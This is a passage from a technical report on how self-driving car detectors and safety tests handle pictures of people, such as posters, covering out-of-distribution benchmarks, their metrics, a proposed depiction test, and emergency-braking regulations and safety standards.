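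The strength of that objection depends on how often each kind appears. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of pedestrian look-alike, and that the second most common appears half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. Labelling the ten most common kinds would cover 39% of encounters, and labelling the 100 most common would cover 69%. Collecting examples would then remove a large part of the problem early, but progress would be slow afterwards. Schmarje and colleagues similarly suggest prioritising training data on objects that are likely to appear in traffic over those that rarely matter there, such as many of COCO's accessories.

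Look-alikes without their own class would mostly cause needless braking, because the detector would still classify them as pedestrians. This is tolerable if it is rare. Adding a class for pictured people allows a more dangerous error, in which the detector classifies a real person as a picture. Even when "picture" scores highest, a score of 0.25 for "person" is far above the 0.1% at which a car with no gentler option should brake, so the planner needs the scores for every class, not only the top one. The training set also needs many images of people standing in front of posters. Otherwise, the detector could learn to classify any figure beside a film title and a printed border as a picture, including a passenger waiting for a bus.

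## Benchmarks for unknown objects on the road

Researchers compare uncertainty scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test images with fixed scoring rules. The images contain objects outside the trained classes, and a useful score is higher for those objects than for everything else. The results depend heavily on which unknown objects the designers chose and how often they appear.

### Measuring warnings about rare objects

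Most of these benchmarks use one or more of three metrics:

- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random unknown object gets a higher uncertainty score than a random known one. Random scores give 50% and perfect ones 100%.
- Average precision summarises how many of the flagged objects are really unknown. To calculate it, researchers rank all objects from most to least suspicious, note the precision at each unknown object in the ranking, and average these values.
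- The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) uses a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the unknown objects. It is the share of known objects that this threshold also flags, so lower is better.

Suppose a ranking of ten objects places the unknown ones first, third and tenth. The precision at those places is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/10, so the average precision is 66%. The AUROC is 62%. If 990 easily recognised known objects were added below these ten, the average precision would still be 66%, but the AUROC would rise to 99.7%. Street images contain large areas that are easy to recognise, such as sky and empty road, so a detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms.

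Some researchers define FPR95 the other way round. Montoya and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of known objects pass. Their false positives are the unknown objects that also pass. Figures from the two conventions are not comparable.

Rarity has an even larger effect on the share of flags that are correct. Suppose a detector produces 100,000 detections, of which 100 are depictions, and a score flags 95% of the depictions at a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 depictions correctly and 4,995 other detections wrongly, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. At the same rates, that share would be much higher on a test set where depictions are more common.

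| Depictions among 100,000 detections | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% |

If the scores of known objects and depictions follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with this FPR95 has an AUROC of 99%. Its false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of its flags in the first row to be correct.

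### Unknown objects pixel by pixel

The best-known road benchmarks test segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. In *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019) pasted objects from 12 classes absent from Cityscapes, including cows, sofas and aeroplanes, into Cityscapes photographs. In one of their examples, a network labels a tiger "person" with high confidence. The main test set has 1,000 images, and about 2.4% of the scored pixels belong to pasted objects.

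A network could learn to recognise signs of pasting instead of the objects. To make this harder, the group matched each object's colour and brightness to its surroundings and added artificial fog to some images. They also kept the test labels secret and planned to update a second test set every few months, replacing its objects with new ones from the internet. They ranked methods by average precision because pixels of known classes greatly outnumber pixels of unknown objects.

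Fishyscapes later gained a set of real photographs from LostAndFound, an older dataset of small obstacles on German streets. *OoDDINO* (2025), which introduces a method for finding unknown objects, compares results on both sets. The table gives four of these results, in percent.

| Method | AUROC, pasted objects | Average precision, pasted objects | FPR95, pasted objects | Average precision, real obstacles |
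|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 93.1 | 26.8 | 23.3 | 40.3 |
| Feature distance (Mahalanobis) | 96.8 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 56.6 |
| Standardised raw scores (SML) | 97.3 | 66.7 | 12.1 | 22.7 |
| OoDDINO | 99.8 | 95.3 | 0.3 | 93.1 |

Feature distance and SML have almost the same AUROC and FPR95 on pasted objects, but their average precision differs by 39 points. Their order reverses on real obstacles, so a single dataset is not enough to rank methods.

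The improvement since 2019 is large, but some of it may come from better segmentation networks. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) measured an average precision of only 5.6% for the softmax score on the real obstacles, compared with 40.3% in the newer table.

Chan and colleagues built two test sets from real photographs and kept the labels private. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 images from the internet with 26 types of unknown object, such as animals and unusual vehicles, which can appear anywhere in the scene. An object counts as unknown if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes that researchers normally use. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images with 31 types of obstacle, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps, and only the road area counts. The next table gives some of the first results in percent. The figures for random scores are calculated from the share of unknown pixels.

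| Method | Average precision, RoadAnomaly21 | FPR95, RoadAnomaly21 | Average precision, RoadObstacle21 | FPR95, RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 14.4 | 95 | 0.3 | 95 |
| Deep ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 1.1 | 77.2 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 |
| Highest softmax score | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |

The softmax score reaches 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, only about twice the random level, and 15.7% on RoadObstacle21, about 50 times the random level. The random level is high on RoadAnomaly21 because unknown objects fill about a seventh of its scored pixels, far more than on an ordinary street. The ensemble did worse than a single network's softmax score on both sets, although it takes several times as much computation to run. The best method used a network that had been trained on images of other objects to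 spread its scores for them evenly over the known classes.

Pixel scores also favour large objects. If an image contains a trailer of 40,000 pixels and a toy of 400, a method that finds only the trailer has found 99% of the unknown pixels but half of the objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also counted connected regions. At their most lenient overlap requirement, the maximised-entropy method found 177 of the 262 unknown regions in RoadAnomaly21, missed 85 and added 413 false ones. Their summary score is

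F₁ = 2TP / (2TP + FN + FP)

where TP, FN and FP are the numbers of regions found, missed and falsely added. This gives 354/852, or 41.5%. Averaged over stricter requirements as well, it was 34.5%, which is a much less impressive result than an average precision of 85.5%.

Later methods score higher on RoadAnomaly, the 60-image forerunner of RoadAnomaly21. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) ranks OoDDINO first, with an average precision of 95.2% and an FPR95 of 2.1%. A method that used a large pretrained network without further training had an average precision of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%. Researchers still use these sets, for example in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), but the top scores are so high that new methods are hard to distinguish. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers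 can overfit to small test sets, and that their benchmark cannot certify a system for use on real roads.

### Synthetic weather and rare obstacles

In real photographs, unknown objects and bad weather rarely vary independently, so their effects are hard to separate. For *MUAD*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) generated 10,413 street images with a physics-based renderer, which let them control both. They trained networks on 3,420 normal-weather images that excluded nine classes, including bears, cows, bicycles and garbage bags. The 6,501 test images are divided into seven groups, with and without these unknown objects and with different strengths of fog, rain or snow.

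The group expected weather to raise aleatoric uncertainty and unknown objects to raise epistemic uncertainty. The table gives the results for one network's ordinary softmax score.

| Images with unknown objects | AUROC | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 86.2% | 26% | 39.4% |
| Moderate fog, rain or snow | 63.5% | 11.9% | 67.5% |
| Heavy fog, rain or snow | 60.2% | 10.7% | 75.5% |

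In heavy weather, the score barely separated unknown objects from known ones, probably because the network's uncertainty was high for everything, not only for unknown objects such as cows. Calibration also worsened. On images without unknown objects, the expected calibration error rose from 0.014 in normal weather to 0.457 in heavy weather, so confidence and accuracy differed by about 46 percentage points on average. An ensemble reduced the error only to 0.450.

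*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tests whether detectors find rare objects. It contains 1,500 scenes selected from three driving datasets recorded in Germany, Singapore and China, with 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes. Each object had to be in or about to enter a possible path of the car, and had to either belong to an uncommon class, such as a dog or a stroller, or be an unusual example of a common one. More than 90% of the objects are from uncommon classes.

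Most of the scenes come from a collection of a million, which the group first filtered with software. The software grouped lidar points into objects, removed the ground and background, and then removed anything an existing detector had recognised as a common road user. People checked the remaining tenth by hand.

The filter works well for objects that detectors miss, but it would have removed a pedestrian look-alike, such as a mannequin, if the existing detector had confidently labelled it "pedestrian". CODA therefore probably contains fewer confident mistakes of this kind than the original drives did.

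In 2022, Li, Chen and colleagues measured average recall, the share of labelled objects that a detector finds, averaged over several requirements for how well its boxes must fit. The best detector reached 12.8% on CODA, compared with 40.4% on BDD100k, the dataset it was trained on. Under the loosest requirement, it found 23.2% of CODA's objects. ORE, a detector designed to mark unfamiliar objects as "unknown", reached 8.3% overall and 3.4% on the uncommon classes.

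CODA's main score ignores class names because the group considers finding an obstacle more important than identifying it. A detector that labels a dog "pedestrian" therefore gets full credit. The score also does not penalize false alarms, since CODA labels only some of the objects in each scene and a box around an unlabeled object may be correct. Both choices make sense for obstacles in the lane, but they mean that CODA cannot measure needless braking for a poster.

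### Rejecting a whole scene

Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, define a single task in which a detector must reject images too unlike its training data. In the images it accepts, it must find objects accurately and give calibrated scores, even when they are blurred or foggy.

The driving detectors were trained on nuImages, a collection of street scenes, and tested on 45,000 images from BDD100k, including artificially degraded versions. Another 110,000 images contain none of the trained classes. They are general photographs, pictures of plants and animals, and close-ups of house numbers.

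For each image, the software takes the three detections with the highest scores, subtracts each score from 1 and averages the results. It rejects the image if this average is above a threshold. The group set the threshold by blacking out the labelled objects in familiar photographs, without using any unfamiliar ones.

Their calibration measure also takes into account how well the boxes fit. For the detections of one class, sorted into bins by score, it is

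LaECE = Σ (Nⱼ / N) × |pⱼ − precisionⱼ × IoUⱼ|

Here Nⱼ is the number of detections in bin j, N is the total, pⱼ is their average score, and IoUⱼ is the average overlap of the correct boxes with the annotators' boxes. The group then averages over the classes. If detections scored at 0.8 are correct 90% of the time and the correct boxes overlap by 0.8 on average, the bin's error is the difference between 0.8 and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is 0.08.

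A simple correction fitted to the validation images reduced this error for Faster R-CNN from 26.5% to 9.8%. The detector's image scores separated familiar from unfamiliar scenes with an AUROC of 97.3%. The overall score, which combines rejection with detection quality on clear and degraded images, was 43.0% for Faster R-CNN and 44.7% for ATSS, a faster type of detector. Poor detection on degraded images accounts for much of the gap to 100%.

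A poster hardly affects this kind of rejection. Suppose the three highest scores in a street scene are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, for two cars and a pedestrian. The image's uncertainty is 0.027. If the detector also labels a poster "pedestrian" with a score of 0.97, the poster replaces the real pedestrian among the top three, and the uncertainty falls to 0.020, making the scene look more familiar. Even if the software rejected the image, a driverless car in the middle of a street would still have to respond to what was ahead.

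### Known objects counted as unknown

Test designers sometimes accidentally include trained classes among their unknown objects. *ICONIC-444* (2026) distinguishes categorical contamination, in which an "unknown" class overlaps with a trained one, from incidental contamination, in which an "unknown" image happens to contain a known object.

Chan and colleagues point out that LostAndFound treats children and bicycles as unknown objects, although both occur in the Cityscapes training images. A network that correctly recognises a child as a person would therefore lose points for not flagging the child as unknown. Chan and colleagues removed the images with children and bicycles from LostAndFound before using it. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) repeats their criticism.

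In the main test for detectors, researchers run a detector on images that are supposed to contain no objects from the trained classes, and count every box as an error. Montoya and colleagues found people and parts of people in these images, some labelled and some not. A correct "person" box on one of them counted as an error, and an uncertainty score was rated better if it marked that box as uncertain. A method could therefore look better because it gave low confidence to unusual views of real people.

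### Unknown objects in the training images

The opposite problem occurs when the training images contain unlabeled "unknown" objects. The detector then learns to treat them as background, so testing on them does not show how it would react to something new. Oksuz and colleagues argue that nobody can clearly separate unknown objects from background unless every pixel of the training images has a label, and they therefore test whole images instead of individual detections.

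In part of the UNCOVER evaluation, Schmarje and colleagues used traffic signs and traffic lights in BDD100k as unknown objects by leaving their labels out of training. However, these objects still appeared in the training images as unlabelled background.

BDD-Anomaly, a segmentation benchmark, removes images that contain the unknown classes from the training set. One variant, described in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024), treats only trains and motorcycles as unknown and keeps the images with bicycles, which become a known class.

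Removing images that contain posters from the training data would be a poor choice. Posters are so common in city images that this would discard a large part of the data. The resulting detector would also differ from those in deployed cars, which were trained on images with posters as unlabelled background. A test relevant to deployed cars would check whether a detector mistakes posters for people after that training.

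### Tests sorted by similarity

Many unknown objects in these benchmarks look nothing like a road user, which makes them easier to reject. When Oksuz and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN trained on everyday objects, its AUROC was 99.8% for house numbers but 83.7% for general photographs, which are closer to its training data. An average over both is a poor measure of performance on the difficult cases.

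Montoya and colleagues rebuilt the detection test to separate such cases. They manually removed images containing trained classes and sorted the rest into "near" images, which contain objects similar to a trained class, such as laptops for a detector trained on televisions, and "far" images, which do not. They then added measures of how the detector handles each labelled unknown object.

Suppose a test contains 200 foxes. The detector labels 60 of them "dog", marks 28 as unknown, and puts no box on the other 112. The share mistaken for a known class, which the group calls the normalised open-set error, is 30%, and the recall for unknown objects is 14%. AUROC would exclude the 112 foxes without a box because it scores only detections.

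On average, the methods correctly identified about 14% of near objects, which would include a picture of a person. For the images least similar to the training data, most methods found about 3%, and those using internal features found about 9%. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear difference between the groups.

The driving part of the test, however, has no near group. Montoya and colleagues classed all 3,568 images for the BDD100k detector as "farther" because everyday photographs differ so much from street scenes. The driving part therefore leaves out the objects a detector is most likely to mistake for pedestrians.

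Other recent tests draw known and unknown objects from the same source. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) randomly divides a dataset's classes into known and unknown, and argues that almost no real system can rule out a large overlap between the two. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) looks for unknown objects in the validation set of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. An earlier review had found that 2,597 of the set's 50,000 images fit none of the 1,000 classes. A method cannot pass such a test by detecting a different camera or style of photograph. Neither test concerns driving, but the same approach would suit posters of people, which appear in the same street images as real pedestrians.

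### How the benchmarks treat pictured people

None of these road benchmarks reports a separate score for pictures of people. Their rules mostly exclude such pictures or count them as part of something else.

| Benchmark | Likely treatment of a pictured person |
|---|---|
| Fishyscapes | Part of the background, or left out of scoring if Cityscapes gives it no class |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Part of a bus or building, or left out as irrelevant |
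| RoadObstacle21 | Left out if it is beside the road; drivable road if it is a flat image on the surface |
| MUAD | Not among the nine unknown classes |
| CODA | Left out unless it is an object that blocks the car's path |
| Self-aware detection | No separate label; the detector accepts or rejects the whole image |

If a poster in Fishyscapes has the same label as the building behind it, every poster pixel that a method flags as unfamiliar counts as a false positive, which could lower the method's score.

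*DriveOSS* (2026), a newer benchmark for lidar, has a similar gap. Its annotators label an object as unknown only if it is on the drivable surface or right next to it. Permanent objects away from the road, such as bus shelters, do not count in the results, so a life-size advertisement on a shelter would not affect a method's score.

Schmarje and colleagues count false bounding boxes within the road area, where drawings and shadows can cause them. Their depth check reduced these by 18.4% on average. The count does not separate drawings of people from other marks, and it misses posters beside the road.

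It is also hard to tell from the reported scores how well a method handles real pedestrians. CODA groups them with cyclists and vehicles when it reports scores for common classes. In MUAD, the usual accuracy measure averages over 16 known classes, so a drop of 32 points for pedestrians alone would lower it by only two points. The false-positive rate is equally uninformative about them. MUAD's images have about 2.1 million pixels, and a pedestrian 100 pixels tall might cover 3,000. A false-positive rate of 1% could therefore consist of scattered pixels along the edges of buildings or include seven entire pedestrians.

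### A direct test on labelled depictions

EuroCity's separate class for depictions and reflections makes a more direct test possible without new driving. It would measure how often a detector takes pictures for people and how often an uncertainty score casts doubt on real people. It could run as follows:

1. Choose images from cities that neither the detector nor the uncertainty method has used for training or for setting thresholds.
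2. Have annotators divide the labelled figures into printed pictures, screens and reflections, and note whether each shows a whole body.
3. Match each figure with a real pedestrian of similar height in pixels, with a similar share of the body visible and in similar light.
4. Run the detector and record the highest "pedestrian" score for each figure and each real person, with zero for those it misses.
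5. Apply the uncertainty method to every "pedestrian" box and record which ones it flags as doubtful.

Matching by size is necessary because detectors tend to give large, clear figures higher scores. If most posters were large and most pedestrians were distant, the posters could score higher on average even if the detector scored real people higher at every size. The simplest summary is the share of pairs in which the real person scores higher than the picture. A detector that could not distinguish them would get about 50%.

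The results also need to be counted at the thresholds a car would use. The figures below are invented and assume 500 printed pictures and 500 matched pedestrians.

| Result | Pictures | Real pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| No "pedestrian" box | 200 | 50 |
| "Pedestrian" box, flagged as doubtful | 150 | 45 |
| "Pedestrian" box, not flagged | 150 | 405 |

Without the uncertainty method, the detector mistakes 60% of the pictures for people, and each mistake could cause a false stop if the picture were near the car's path. If the car ignored the boxes that the method flags, it would treat only 30% of the pictures as people. But it would also ignore 45 (10%) of the 450 pedestrians the detector had found, in addition to the 50 the detector had missed.

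The equal numbers make the flags look more useful than they would be on a street. If a city had 10,000 pedestrians for every 100 pictures, the same rates would produce 900 flags on real people and 30 on pictures. Disregarding all flagged boxes would then prevent up to 30 false stops but ignore 900 pedestrians. Reporting only the reduction in false stops would hide the ignored pedestrians, so researchers should always publish both counts, with separate figures for each size range.

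The number of different posters also limits what can be learned from the test. In EuroCity, a car waiting behind a bus may have recorded the same advertisement many times, and a film campaign can appear in several cities. Fifty images of one actor are much weaker evidence than one image each of 50 actors. Researchers should count each design once and keep all copies of the tested designs out of the images used to set thresholds. For the pedestrians, if the system wrongly doubted 10% of 500 independent examples, the margin of error would be about 2.6 percentage points.

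Real people standing in front of posters need their own group in the benchmark, because a method could wrongly assign high uncertainty to them far more often than to other pedestrians. Such scenes are probably rare in EuroCity, and matching by size and lighting would not select them. Researchers could search for real pedestrians whose boxes overlap a labelled depiction, and photograph more if there were too few. They would need recorded drives or a printed figure on a test track to learn whether a false box makes the car stop.

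## Crash-test dummies, false-braking tests and safety standards

Official tests of pedestrian braking use a dummy, so a car can pass them only by braking for an object that is not a person. The UN and US rules on emergency braking include several such tests and a few tests for needless braking, but none in which the car must drive past a picture of a person.

### Dummies that look human to sensors

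UN Regulation 152 covers automatic emergency braking in cars and vans. It calls for a soft child dummy with moving limbs that resembles a human to whichever sensors the car uses, and it refers to ISO 19206-2, an international standard for pedestrian targets. The regulation's text appears in *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft from Australia's Department of Infrastructure that would apply the regulation to new models in Australia from November 2027.

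The dummy needs different features for each sensor. For cameras, it needs a human outline, clothes and skin tones. Lidar measures the dummy's shape with infrared light, so the clothing has to reflect infrared about as strongly as ordinary clothes do. Foam reflects little radar, so makers add material that brings the echo close to a person's. The swinging legs move at different speeds from the body, which gives the radar signal a pattern typical of someone walking.

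A detector trained to treat every imitation of a person as background could learn to ignore the dummy and fail the test. Manufacturers can avoid this by labelling dummies as pedestrians, or by giving them a separate class that the car also brakes for. A class limited to flat pictures would not cause the problem, because the dummy is a solid object. It stands in the lane, so the car has to avoid it as it would a statue or a cardboard cut-out.

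The opposite risk is that a detector learns to recognise the dummy itself. Regulation 152 requires the approval documents to describe the target in enough detail for others to reproduce it. This makes tests repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know what the car will face. A car that brakes reliably for this dummy may brake less reliably for a child in a costume or a long coat.

### One crossing child in Regulation 152

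The regulation's pedestrian test has a single scenario, in which the child dummy crosses the road at 5 km/h in daylight. The crossing is timed so that the middle of the car's front would hit the dummy if the car did not brake. A passenger car is tested at about 20, 40 and 60 km/h, once lightly loaded and once at its maximum weight.

To pass, the car must avoid the dummy at test speeds up to 40 km/h, but it may hit the dummy at up to 25 km/h when the test speed is 50 km/h, and at up to 35 km/h when it is 60 km/h. Slowing from 60 to 35 km/h removes about two-thirds of the car's kinetic energy.

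Each combination of speed and load needs two successful runs, for a total of at least 12. The car may repeat a failed run, but no more than 10% of the pedestrian runs can fail, so the basic programme allows one failure. Even 12 successes out of 12 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system fails in fewer than about 22% of such runs. The regulation therefore also requires manufacturers to document that the system performs reliably.

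These speed limits apply only if the situation is "unambiguous". There must be one pedestrian, whose silhouette and movement "relate to a human being", with no other objects close by. A passenger leaning against a bus advertisement does not meet this condition. Outside the listed conditions, the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its strategy. The manufacturer must demonstrate this, and the testing body can add its own checks, but the regulation sets no impact speed limit for such cases.

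### Five pedestrian scenarios in the US rule

The US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, is more demanding. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, the government's online copy of the rule (eCFR), sets out these pedestrian tests.

| Dummy | What it does | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Crosses from the right at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
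| Adult | Crosses from the left at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Child | Crosses from behind two parked cars at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Adult | Stands in the lane with its back to the car | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Adult | Walks along the lane, away from the car, at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The car must warn the driver and brake without touching the dummy in any of them.

The standing-adult test is the most useful of these for a system that tries to ignore pictures of people, because the dummy's legs stay still and a system that treats motionless figures as posters would hit it. The same system could pass Regulation 152, where the child is always walking. Neither rule includes a person pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe.

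To avoid all contact, a car must brake before the pedestrian reaches its path. With half a second to react and a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a car at 60 km/h has to decide to brake about 26 metres before it reaches the dummy. A dummy crossing at 5 km/h is then about 2.1 metres from the centre of the car's path, or more than a metre outside the path of a car 1.8 metres wide. An actor printed on a parked bus could be just as close. The dummy's movement is the main evidence that it will enter the lane. A system that brakes without waiting for that evidence would pass this test more easily but would also stop for more posters.

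The rule applies to vehicles built from 1 September 2029, but on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031, with a further year for small manufacturers. The headline of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* presents the extension as settled. According to FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, it is only a notice of proposed rulemaking, so the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final version. An industry lawsuit against the rule was on hold in the spring, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

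NHTSA justifies the delay by saying that the technology has improved less than it expected. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, calls the delay unnecessary. In a statement quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), the group finds it odd that the same department is speeding up approval of autonomous vehicles, which also depend on automatic braking.

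Euro NCAP, the European organisation that gives new cars star ratings, also tests pedestrian braking with dummies. Since 2026, its ratings have had a separate stage for crash avoidance. Cars earn points for their performance, but a low score does not keep a car off the market, so Euro NCAP could try a new test before a regulator makes it compulsory.

### Tests for needless braking

FMVSS 127 has two tests for needless braking, both at 80 km/h in daylight. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in roadworks. In the other, it passes between two imitation cars parked 4.5 metres apart. The car fails if its automatic braking adds 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²) to any deceleration from the driver's own braking.

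The steel plate is a problem mainly for radar, because it returns a strong echo even though the car can drive over it. The gap between parked cars tests whether the system can detect that they are outside the car's path. Neither test includes a human figure of any kind. The rule also requires the track to be clear of other objects for 7.4 metres on each side of the car's path, so a bus shelter with a poster could not be placed within that distance.

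It also excludes overhead structures. Truck drivers have told regulators that shadows from overpasses caused false braking, according to *NHTSA*, the trade magazine Land Line's report on the proposed delay. FMVSS 127 does not cover heavy vehicles like theirs, but their complaints suggest that a clean test track removes some known causes of needless braking.

The 0.25 g limit would allow the cautious response described in the earlier examples, slowing at 1.5 metres per second squared to look again. It would also allow a needless slowdown of 10 mph over three seconds, like some of those in NHTSA's Tesla investigation. A stricter limit would catch more false alarms but could also discourage gentle slowing for a figure that might not be a person.

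Regulation 152 takes a different approach. It requires manufacturers to design the system so that it avoids emergency braking when no collision is imminent, and to explain how it handles four scenarios:

- The car turns at a junction in front of an oncoming vehicle that has stopped.
- The vehicle ahead slows and turns off while the car goes straight on.
- The car follows a tight bend with a vehicle, pedestrian dummy or bicycle dummy standing just outside the guard rail, straight ahead of the car as it enters.
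- The car changes lane before reaching a roadworks sign in the middle of its lane.

Manufacturers can support their explanation with simulations, track tests or data from real roads. The testing body asks for a demonstration only if it thinks one is necessary.

The pedestrian dummy in the third scenario comes closest to the printed actor, but that scenario tests path prediction. The car should recognise that the dummy is outside the bend and keep driving, as it should for a real child. The fourth scenario has a flat sign, but the text does not specify a picture of a person on it. A car that treated every pictured person as real could therefore pass the tests in both rules.

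Regulators have replaced unsuitable scenarios before. The first false-braking scenarios in Regulation 152 came from a rule for heavy vehicles on highways, and nobody had checked that they suited cars in towns, according to a Japanese proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The amendment history in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a revision of the scenarios that took effect on 30 September 2021.

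### Hazards without a fault

A car can stop for a poster without having a broken part or a programming error. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover this case well.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning hazards that arise because a system that works as specified is not good enough for a situation, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that set off a hazardous response, such as a life-size picture of a person on a bus.

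The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. A car braking for a bus advertisement is a hazardous, unknown scenario until someone observes it. Once it is known, developers have to reduce the risk, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep searching for other hazardous scenarios. Braun and colleagues reported in 2018 that depictions of people were among a detector's most confident errors, so a developer could hardly claim today that the problem was unforeseeable.

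ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles. It treats the training and test data as part of the safety work, so a developer would have to decide whether the data needs to include posters, how annotators should label them and how to check the result. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a type of document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise collision, was its principal author. The standard has long lists of hazards to consider and calls for companies to keep checking after launch whether the assumptions in their argument hold. For example, a company that assumes its cars rarely brake for pictures should count how often they do.

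None of these standards sets a maximum rate for such mistakes. Each developer proposes and defends its own limit, so two companies could follow the same standard and accept very different numbers of needless stops.

### From uncertainty to a safety requirement

In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) describe perception as a link between a situation on the road, the sensor data it produces, and a concept such as "pedestrian". As an example, they define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor inside a vehicle. By this definition, a printed image of an actor is not a pedestrian.

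Perceptual uncertainty is what remains unknown about the true situation after the system has produced its output. It differs from the detector's confidence score because it depends on everything engineers know about the system, such as its test results. In the previous section's invented test, for example, only 60% of the "pedestrian" boxes contained a real person, and this would still be true if the detector had given every box a score of 0.97.

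To set safety requirements, engineers list the situations in which a vehicle will operate and estimate the crash risk from a wrong decision in each. From these estimates, they derive what the system has to perceive, at what distance, how quickly, and how much uncertainty can remain.

For example, suppose the analysis allows one needless emergency stop for a picture every 100,000 km, and the car passes a life-size picture near its path every 10 km. The car can then brake hard for at most one picture in 10,000. If the detector labels 30% of the pictures "person", later checks have to recognize all but one of every 3,000 mislabeled pictures as pictures.

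The limit on dismissing a real pedestrian as a picture would be far tighter. If the car meets a pedestrian near its path every kilometre, and the analysis allows one such mistake every 10 million km, the car can dismiss at most one pedestrian in 10 million. Showing that with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million encounters without a mistake.

Using two independent checks could make this more practical. If the car ignores a figure only when both checks call it a picture, each check could be allowed to wrongly dismiss about one person in 3,200. Engineers could test that with about 9,600 encounters per check. They would also have to show that the two checks rarely fail on the same person, such as a passenger leaning against a bus.

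Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of perceptual uncertainty. The table applies them to pictures of people.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of the concept | The labelling guide doesn't say whether "person" includes pictures |
| Coverage of situations in development | The test set has posters but no people standing in front of them |
| The situation itself | The figure is far away or partly hidden |
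| Sensors | Only three lidar points land on the figure |
| Labelling | An annotator marks a poster as a pedestrian |
| The trained model | The detector has not learned to tell print from skin |
| Difference between development and use | A city installs video screens that were not in the data |

For the last two rows, the paper suggests measurements the car can make while driving, such as model confidence and the novelty of the input. As earlier sections explained, both can fail to flag a clear poster. The earlier rows are more promising because engineers can correct a definition, a label or a gap in the test set before the car is on the road. This position paper has no experiments and leaves open how to measure the combined effect of the seven sources.

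### Evidence for driverless vehicles

Rules for driverless vehicles rely more on this kind of argument than on a fixed set of track tests. The UN working party responsible for Regulation 152 also drafts the rules on automated driving systems, which combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, track and public-road tests, and monitoring after launch. The manufacturer is responsible for identifying the rare objects its vehicles will meet and showing how the vehicles respond.

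Regulation 152 also allows a car that drives itself part of the time to suspend its emergency braking while the automated system is driving, but only if the car can avoid collisions at least as well without that braking. Uber's test vehicle in Tempe would probably not have met this condition, because Volvo's emergency braking was switched off and Uber's own system delayed braking by a second.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles, which must aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Lewis (2026), in *Driverless cars in London*, a research paper for the London Assembly, notes that the government adopted a similar standard in 2022 and that it requires vehicles to be safer than an average driver. The legal framework was still incomplete in January 2026, and the government plans to implement the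 Act fully in the second half of 2027.

A careful and competent driver does not stop for a film advertisement, so such a stop would count against a vehicle under this standard. But the Act contains no test for particular objects. A company could present good overall crash figures even if its vehicle sometimes stopped for pictures, because one needless stop in 100,000 km would barely affect them. The authorities could ask for separate evidence on pedestrian look-alikes in the safety case, including how often the vehicle dismissed a real person. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, and they could establish facts missing from the London report.

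### Whether to require a test with pictures

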